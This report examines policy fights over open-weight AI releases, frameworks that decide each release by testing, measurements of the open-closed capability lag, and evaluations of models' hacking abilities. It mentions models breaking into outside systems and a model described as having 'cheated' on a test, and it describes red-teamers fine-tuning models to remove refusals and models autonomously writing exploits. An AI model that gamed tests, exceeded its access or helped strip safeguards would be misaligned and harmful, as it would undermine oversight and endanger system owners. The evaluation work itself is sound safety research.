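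A company can have a selfish reason to publish a model as well as to withhold one. In an October 2022 email, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. Willison (2026) reproduces the email, which became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

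### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it uses fear of AI to obtain rules that it can easily meet and its competitors can't. He made the charge in October 2025, when he called the company's strategy "sophisticated" and "based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He made it again after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, and warned that the United States would lose the AI race if it adopted controls that other countries ignored (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

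Anthropic would gain from weaker open competitors. Axios argued in July that if open models succeed, AI becomes more like a commodity, which could reduce Anthropic's and OpenAI's profit margins just as both prepare to go public. Anthropic also spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI but less than the largest technology companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In June, Anthropic proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue.

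Amodei answered in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. He said many of the rules it supports exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. His July statement is also evidence against the simplest version of the charge, because he opposed a ban on Chinese open models while acknowledging that it would protect American AI companies from competition.

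Mishcon de Reya thinks exempting smaller developers is the right structure, but doesn't want AI companies to set the thresholds alone. Kahn compares AI with restaurants. Large chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so a small extra cost may matter more in one industry than in the other.

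The exemptions answer the charge for start-ups but not for the companies that publish the strongest open models. Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta are the open-weight developers most able to take customers from Anthropic, and a threshold based on capability would cover their best models. These companies might also find the same test harder to pass, because a closed developer can add a filter or monitor its users, while an open developer has to show that its model is safe after strangers have altered it. Equal rules could therefore prevent developers from releasing the weights of the most capable models.

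Whether that outcome would be justified depends on whether the danger is real. Anthropic's financial interest is a good reason for someone else to set the thresholds and run the tests, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can recall a published model.

### Whether closed developers can be trusted with the control

Microsoft and the other signatories object that closed models can be breached, be misused or fail without outsiders noticing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Axios and Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). Mishcon de Reya takes OpenAI's case as evidence that safeguards imposed on customers give no protection when the developer switches them off for its own tests.

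These failures are strong evidence that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe, but weaker evidence for publishing them. They happened while the companies were developing or testing the models, and a developer that plans to publish its weights can make the same mistakes at those stages.

A developer that keeps its weights private can still respond after something goes wrong. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer, and introduced closer monitoring and stricter test environments. If the weights of the models involved had been public, OpenAI could have changed only its own copies.

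Brockman wrote in his August post that OpenAI had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. This admission supports both sides of the debate. Critics can reasonably ask why the public should trust a company that misjudged its own product. But such a company could also publish the weights of a dangerous model by mistake, and then it could not correct the error.

A developer can correct a model with private weights only if nobody has stolen them, since it can't recall stolen weights any more than published ones, and only if it is willing to act. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among other teams, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*. When Brockman acknowledged the underestimate in August, the company had not said who now approved those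 assessments or whether that person could stop a launch.

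## The case for deciding each release by testing

The two camps already agree on part of a compromise, since the open letter's signatories admit that open weights carry risks and Amodei welcomes open models that aren't dangerous. Some researchers have built on this to propose a general rule, under which developers test each model, publish its weights if the danger is small, and otherwise restrict or withhold them. A company that followed the rule would have no fixed position on openness and might publish one model but keep its successor private.

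*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes what happens without such a rule. Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, a free download with few restrictions, then beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks after an update in May 2025. Those benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may still have been the safer model, but the two companies had no common test that could have shown which was safer.

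### Four levels of access

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels outline four levels of access. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment from which they couldn't download the weights. If no level of access were safe enough, the developer would not release the model at all.

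Downloads for approved researchers are the weakest part of this plan because the weights can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA did. A sandbox avoids that problem, but somebody has to pay to run it, and the researchers depend on whoever pays.

A developer who wanted to release a model at a more open level would have to show how it performs in specific threat scenarios. Özcan and colleagues suggest presenting the results as a safety case, which makes a precise claim about the model, gives the evidence and explains how the evidence supports the claim. The developer would then have to show that openness is safe, whereas AI Frontiers would place the burden of proof on regulators. Better ways of tracing copies might later let developers publish models that they would have to restrict today.

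The paper leaves the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry. Those specialists may disagree: in 2025 the US National Academies concluded that specialised biological design tools couldn't produce a pandemic pathogen on their own, while RAND warned that general language models were approaching expert level in biology. An institute that relied on one report might set a stricter threshold than an institute that relied on the other. Özcan and colleagues eventually want enforceable international standards, but until those exist the developer still decides whether to release the weights.

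### From a list of risks to a release decision

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure in more detail. Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, and the model developer Z.ai wrote the framework and published it that November, so Z.ai helped write rules for its own products. The framework applies only to open models near the frontier and has six stages.

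The developer first identifies what could go wrong. For example, someone might remove the model's refusals, or a business might accidentally weaken them while fine-tuning on harmless data. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off the list because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But Concordia's own shutdown tests on an unfiltered DeepSeek model are at least a reason to keep investigating whether it does.

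The developer next sets thresholds by considering what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues give no numbers and recommend an overall judgement, so a release that is too dangerous now might become acceptable once computer security improves. They insist that an open model crosses a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't rely on filters or account bans.

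In the analysis stage, testers attack the weights as a criminal might, by fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks or editing it directly. Ordinary questioning only shows the least that a model can do. The testers then estimate marginal risk by comparing the altered model with tools that people already have. How thoroughly they must test depends on the comparison:

| Capability compared with the best closed models | Checks before release |
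|---|---|
| Above them | The most intensive tests and an outside audit, with continued monitoring afterwards |
| About equal | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below | Simplified tests and self-regulation |

OpenAI's gpt-oss shows why it matters to compare a new release with the open models already available. Its larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. But leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well, so people who wanted this knowledge could already get much of it. This reasoning can overlook small increases that add up over successive releases, so Tse and colleagues tell developers to review the cumulative trend as well.

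The evaluation stage sorts models into three zones. The developer can release the weights of a green model, whose remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. A yellow model gets a staged or restricted release, such as API access while the assessment continues. If a model is red, the developer suspends its release and reassesses it.

Mitigation then must rely mainly on measures that take effect before release or survive it, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. The final stage, governance, assigns duties to hosting sites and companies that modify the model, as well as to the developer. Tse and colleagues do not settle who is responsible when a stranger alters a model and uses it to do harm.

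### Which attackers the tests should imitate

A test result depends heavily on the kind of attacker the testers assume. In a trial from March 2026, novices with access to several leading language models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. Trained virologists, who need less help with the basics, might have gained much less.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, examined how twelve developers describe potential attackers in their safety policies. The coding company Magic was unusually specific about cyberattacks, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Nvidia described no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek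 and MiniMax had largely published no descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

Zhang proposes describing every attacker by the same six attributes, each divided into four or five levels. Two examples show how the profiles differ:

| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Criminal hacking group |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Low | Moderate |
| Knowledge of the field | Graduate training in microbiology | Limited |
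| Organisation | Alone | Five people with an informal leader |
| Equipment | Shared university laboratory | Commercial attack tools, rented computers |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to one week |

The researcher already knows the biology, so testers should ask people with similar training to plan a project with the model. The hackers have the tools but know little about their target, so a better test is whether the model helps them research it faster over several sessions. A developer that tested both with the same multiple-choice questions could miss how the model would help each of them.

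Zhang also wants developers to record these profiles in a public registry before they know the test results, and outside auditors to check that the tests match the profiles. This would make it harder for developers to choose a weak hypothetical attacker after a worrying result.

Open weights complicate one part of the method. Zhang suggests that testers use clever prompts when playing an unskilled attacker and save fine-tuning for when they play an expert. But Tse and colleagues point out that experts can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. The graduate researcher may therefore have an altered model without knowing how to alter one, and testers should give such a model to whoever plays that role.

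### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says this ability "developed faster than we expected". Only the speed can have been a surprise, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks. During the delay, selected but unnamed security partners used the model in controlled environments.

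Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to the best of his knowledge this was the first time a Chinese laboratory was "publicly justifying a delayed open release of model weights with safety considerations", according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Concordia knows Chinese safety practice well, but it later wrote the November framework with Z.ai, which uses GLM-5.3 as its example of a staged release.

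GLM-5.3 is harder to place in the framework than the example suggests. Its general ability was roughly level with that of the leading closed models, which calls for standard tests. But by Z.ai's own figures, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and trailed both at exploiting them. The framework doesn't settle whether a lead in one skill counts as exceeding the closed frontier, which would have required an outside audit.

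Access for selected partners fits the yellow zone. To justify full release, Z.ai would then have needed evidence that even a maliciously fine-tuned GLM-5.3 posed an acceptable risk. The model's card includes many benchmark scores but no results from the safety assessment. Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its evaluations, but they cite the company's 14 August announcement, which came before the extra two weeks of testing.

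The delay did give Z.ai time to strengthen the model's refusals and let defenders use it before the public could. The company said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, some in the Linux kernel, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more. Two weeks is long enough to warn a program's maintainers and perhaps to write a fix, though many users will install the fix later.

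Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), but these systems protect only the company's own service. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used or modified the model once the delay ended and they could download it.

Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. The licence requires only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before they sell access to the model, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) estimates in *GLM-5.3* that running the model takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, more than most home computers have. But by early September the model's page listed about 410,000 downloads, some of them probably repeats, and 37 compressed versions.

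Even a two-week delay for testing is worthwhile if a bad result would stop the release, but it does little if the weights come out anyway. Z.ai could have extended the delay if its partners had found something serious, whereas it could have done nothing after publication. However, Z.ai announced the length of the delay before the assessment had finished, and TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) was already reporting the two-week schedule on 17 August. Without a published standard for failure, outsiders can't tell whether GLM-5.3 passed a test or was simply released on schedule.

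### What tests miss and who pays for them

GLM-5.3 also supports a more basic objection, that tests before release miss abilities that later fine-tuning brings out. Z.ai made the model by training GLM-5.2 further, which more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting flaws. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another company with enough skill and computing power could have tried the same thing. Testing GLM-5.2 as released would not have shown how much it could improve.

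Testers can fine-tune the model for harm themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but this shows only what they can achieve with their own methods and budget. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models succeed at more cyber tasks when they can generate more text while working, so a test on a small budget may underestimate what an attacker willing to spend more could do.

Machine-learning professor David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but can't show it is safe. That month Anthropic, after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. A developer should therefore treat a clean result as a failure to find danger and leave a wide safety margin before publishing. A developer that demanded proof of safety might never publish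 a capable model again, which is why supporters of open weights distrust a rule that puts the burden of proof on developers.

They can also object that thresholds favour rich companies. Tse and colleagues do not estimate the cost of their tests, but outside audits and trials with trained biologists are expensive. An open developer also faces the lower threshold, so it may have to pay for more testing than a closed competitor with an equally capable model. Simplified tests for weaker models spare most universities and start-ups the full expense, and companies that can pay to train a leading model from scratch can presumably afford the full version. The difficult case is a small team that reaches the frontier cheaply by improving someone else's open model. Public institutes may have to pay to test such models.

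Both camps have reason to worry about a developer abroad that ignores the scheme, since its weights would be available everywhere. Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes to coordinate their standards, but they acknowledge that the British, American and Singaporean institutes have different priorities. Z.ai's framework and DeepSeek's December policy show that Chinese companies may adopt such rules without an American law forcing them to. But both are voluntary, and both compare a new model with those already available. If one careless company publishes a dangerous model, the next company can truthfully report that its own equally dangerous model adds little risk.

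## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Under DeepSeek's policy and Z.ai's framework, the checks on an open model depend on how close it comes to the best closed models. Researchers usually express that distance as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates for 2026 fall between three and seven months.

The lag matters to every side of the debate. It gives defenders time to prepare before open-weight models reach the same capabilities, and it lets Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to better models than those available for download. A company that chooses open weights for privacy or control gets a model roughly as capable as the closed one it could have paid to use several months earlier.

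### AISI's tests of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of leading models since 2023. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of the lag, which covers two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The first part had 70 tasks, each testing one skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, while eight usually need someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens, or fragments of text, per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude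 Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. To take it over, a model had to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

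AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025. Its summary applies the new range to both models, but only GLM-5.2 fits it on both tests. On the network test, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out.

The network result is the weaker evidence. AISI has fewer networks than tasks, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. The network also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warns against applying the result to abilities other than hacking.

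The open models were much cheaper than the closed models they matched. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models on other companies' machines. One limit of the design is that it gave every model the same number of tokens but not the same amount of money. One network run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra runs would help only with steps that V4-Pro sometimes completes.

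AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then repeated the network test on Kimi K3. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten runs. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* names GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 as the leaders in AISI's July results. K3 also did much worse than the leading closed models at writing exploits. The steps differ in difficulty, so the gap in steps can't be converted into months, and the two institutes did not estimate K3's lag.

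### Five estimates for one model

CAISI had already tested GLM-5.2 on a wider range of work in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The assessment uses item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty δ, which is 50% when θ and δ are equal. This lets CAISI compare models that took different sets of tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model at hacking, but a six-month-old one overall.

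yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, got a shorter lag for the same model from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of science, reasoning and computer work.

| Source | What the tests covered | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
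| CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The size of the measured gap depends largely on the choice of benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91% and GPT-5.5 at 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, the scores were 42% and 78%. GPQA Diamond can no longer separate strong models because they all score near the top. Developers can also train for a public test. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test it had written. An unpublished test is better evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar work, though outsiders can't check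 it.

The lag also varies between skills. In *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, the research group Epoch AI reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

Differences in token limits probably explain less, at least for short tasks. CAISI capped PortBench at one million tokens, by a weighted count, which is less than AISI allowed for a single attempt at a narrow task. But when AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones. CAISI also tested the closed models' capabilities with their outer filters switched off, so its estimate of the hacking lag reflects what those models can do. An ordinary customer would get less help from them.

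Researchers also measure the lag in different ways. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had reported a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

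The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. The uncertainty in each score is larger than the difference, so K2.6 might count as caught up. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months. Epoch also thinks its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

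The measured lag also depends on which dates are compared. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before it published the weights, so measuring to the start of sales makes the lag 11 days shorter. The start date is also debatable for Claude Mythos Preview, because most companies couldn't buy it. About five months after its announcement, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar hacking ability had arrived, citing GLM-5.3 as an example. Counting from the announcement makes sense only for defenders who had early access. Barry compared GLM-5.3 with the whole closed frontier on Epoch's cyber index and found a lag of six to seven months.

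### Converting months into ability

How much a four-month lag matters depends on how quickly closed models improve. Mozilla estimated both the lag and the rate of improvement from data published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how many hours they take a skilled person. Mozilla calculated that open models were about 4.4 months behind and that the time horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months.

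If the lag is L months and the closed frontier doubles every d months, closed models have doubled L/d times since they were at the open models' level. The ratio between the two horizons is therefore:

ratio = 2^(L/d)

The gap in ability between open and closed models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. With a lag of 4.4 months and closed models' time horizons doubling every 5.5 months, closed models are 0.8 doublings ahead, so their horizons are about 1.7 times as long. Mozilla puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would manage about seven. If closed models sped up and doubled every 3.9 months, the rate Mozilla gives for open models, the same lag would raise the ratio to about 2.2, and the open model would manage only about five and a half hours.

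The lag can also shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. Suppose closed models' hacking ability doubled every eight months in 2025 and every five and a half months in 2026. Open models that were eight months behind in 2025 and five and a half months behind in 2026 would have had half the ability of closed ones both times. The fall in AISI's estimate is good news for open developers and leaves defenders less time, but it doesn't prove that open models have come closer in ability.

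Even if the ratio stays at 1.7, the difference in hours grows. After another year of doubling every 5.5 months, the closed model in Mozilla's example would handle tasks of about 54 hours and the open one about 31. These horizons are the task lengths at which a model fails half the time, so Mozilla overstates the models' reliability when it writes that either kind "does the job" on tasks under eight hours.

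If both of Mozilla's growth rates continued, open models would catch up with closed ones in about 11 months. Such extrapolations have a poor record. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's index until the lag reached zero on 3 December, but the lag on that date was about three months.

### The releases of October and November 2026

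*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days, using a version of Artificial Analysis's index designed for comparisons over time. For each open model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day that a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. The lag did not shrink steadily. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

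Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight rival to the autumn's closed models. When it appeared in the company's API on 23 October, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58, while Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that no open or soon-to-be-open model had ever ranked so high against the frontier. Moonshot then put the weights on Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Raschka counted the model as 64 days behind when the weights came out on 4 November. The gap would have been 52 days if measured to its first appearance in the API.

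Within a week of that release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. On 3 December it also led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, while K3.1 Pro had 337. No better open model had appeared, so K3.1 Pro's lag had grown daily and reached 93 days. A lag measured on the day an open model is released shows open models at their best, whereas Epoch's daily average also includes the weeks before the next release.

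The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was further back. Amazon published its weights on 1 December, and two days later its score of 323 put it 177 days behind. A company that can't use Chinese models because of the law or its own policy is therefore roughly another three months behind.

### What users give up

Users will notice the gap more on some tasks than on others. In Mozilla's September figures, most of which come from model developers, Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by half a point on a test of command-line tasks. On professional work such as reports and analysis, K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons. The gap was much wider for finding several facts scattered through a very long text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

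A model can also be only a few months behind and still not be good enough for a job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek R1, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do much of the coding that customers pay Anthropic for. R1's lag was only five weeks longer than K3's. For a buyer, the slightly shorter lag mattered less than open models becoming good enough for the work.

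Most published estimates of the lag also describe the largest open models, which many users can't run themselves. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index. The best model that fits on a single server was ten points behind, and the best that fits on one graphics processor was 23 points behind. A hospital or law firm that wants to keep its data on a machine in the office may therefore have to use a model that trails the closed leader by far more than four months.

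## Whether released weights help attackers more than defenders

Defenders can use the lag to estimate roughly when anyone will be able to download a model with a given level of hacking skill, but not how much harm will follow. Criminals had tools for breaking into computers long before language models existed, and security teams can download the same weights as criminals. Judging a release therefore requires estimating how much it changes what each side can do.

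### What marginal risk means

Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) gave this idea its standard form in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They defined marginal risk as the harm people could do with an open model beyond what they could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing technology. They ask six questions about any release:

- Who might misuse the model, and for what?
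- How much of this harm happens already, without open models?
- Which existing defences limit it?
- What does the model add to an attacker's abilities?
- How easily can defenders respond, perhaps by using the same model?
- What does the answer assume, and how uncertain is it?

Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse against these questions and found that most left some unanswered. For example, a researcher might show that a model gives dangerous information but not check whether a search engine gives it too. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers already had good tools for this and defenders could use the models as well. That judgment dates from 2024, when no open model could build a sophisticated attack by itself.

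The answer also depends on what the released model is compared with. Testers often compare it with the best closed models, whose filters they switch off to measure full ability. An ordinary criminal can't do that. If the filters work, the best tool the criminal already has is probably an earlier open model, so a new release can add a lot to what the criminal can do, even if it is well behind the best closed models. The release adds less if the filters are easy to get around, because the criminal could already have used a closed model.

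### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 under test

The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 in July 2026 reassured many people. It used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the most capable closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited the result as a sign that alarm about open models may exceed the threat.

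K3 was still more capable than the models criminals could already download. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model, and got further through the simulated company network. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once someone had given it initial access.

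Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 five weeks after that evaluation. On 17 September, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. In Anthropic's own tests, published on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance.

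The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 scenarios that drew on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, complete interdependent stages and recover from failures. It completed three scenarios at least once and refused none of the work, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

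Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 in October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute gave each model one try per task and ran the code the model submitted, so a plausible description of an attack earned no credit.

| Tester and date | Test | Open model's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Best closed models: 20 of 41 on average |
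| Anthropic, September | Working exploits | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Irregular, October | Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar test |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | ExploitBench, highest of five levels | GLM-5.3: 8 of 41 | GLM-5.2: 0; Claude Opus 4.8: 1 |

The Japanese test is the most useful for estimating marginal risk because it compares GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2, the open model it replaced. GLM-5.2 never reached the highest level, which includes arbitrary code execution and one closely related result. GLM-5.3 reached it eight times, seven of them through arbitrary code execution. In the spring, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had managed this on 21 of the 41 flaws, and almost no other model had managed it. The release of GLM-5.3 gave the public part of an ability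 that had recently been almost exclusive to one restricted model. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks was also cheap, at an estimated $679.

The Japanese institute nearly missed this. On its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, worse than its predecessor, because it never submitted any code on 32 tasks. It scored 8.34 after the testers changed three settings in the software that connected the model to the test. Z.ai reported about 8.7 and CAISI about 9.8, though CAISI counted the best of three tries. Four weeks earlier, the institute had used results from GLM-5.2 to report that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent. A low score can result from the tester's setup, and even a correct score may apply to a model that is about to be replaced.

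High scores may also overstate how well the model can attack real systems. The institute tested V8 by itself, but a real browser surrounds it with further barriers. The flaws were also old enough that GLM-5.3 could have seen descriptions of them in its training data. Irregular found a related problem when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that its researchers examined, code that GLM-5.3 reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. Comparing the code with a recalled original can help locate a planted flaw, but not one that was there from the start.

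In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on AISI's simulated networks. AISI used three new networks with stronger security than its earlier ones, and neither model completed the hardest. Moonshot had said in October that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model still matched a leading closed model from four months earlier in AISI's tests.

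### What defenders gain

Defenders have found many flaws with the same kind of model. Z.ai, working with partners that included Tsinghua University and a Tencent security laboratory, found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that they rated 1,097 of these as medium or high severity and that some were about 40 years old. In Anthropic's restricted programme, Project Glasswing, Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a slightly older version.

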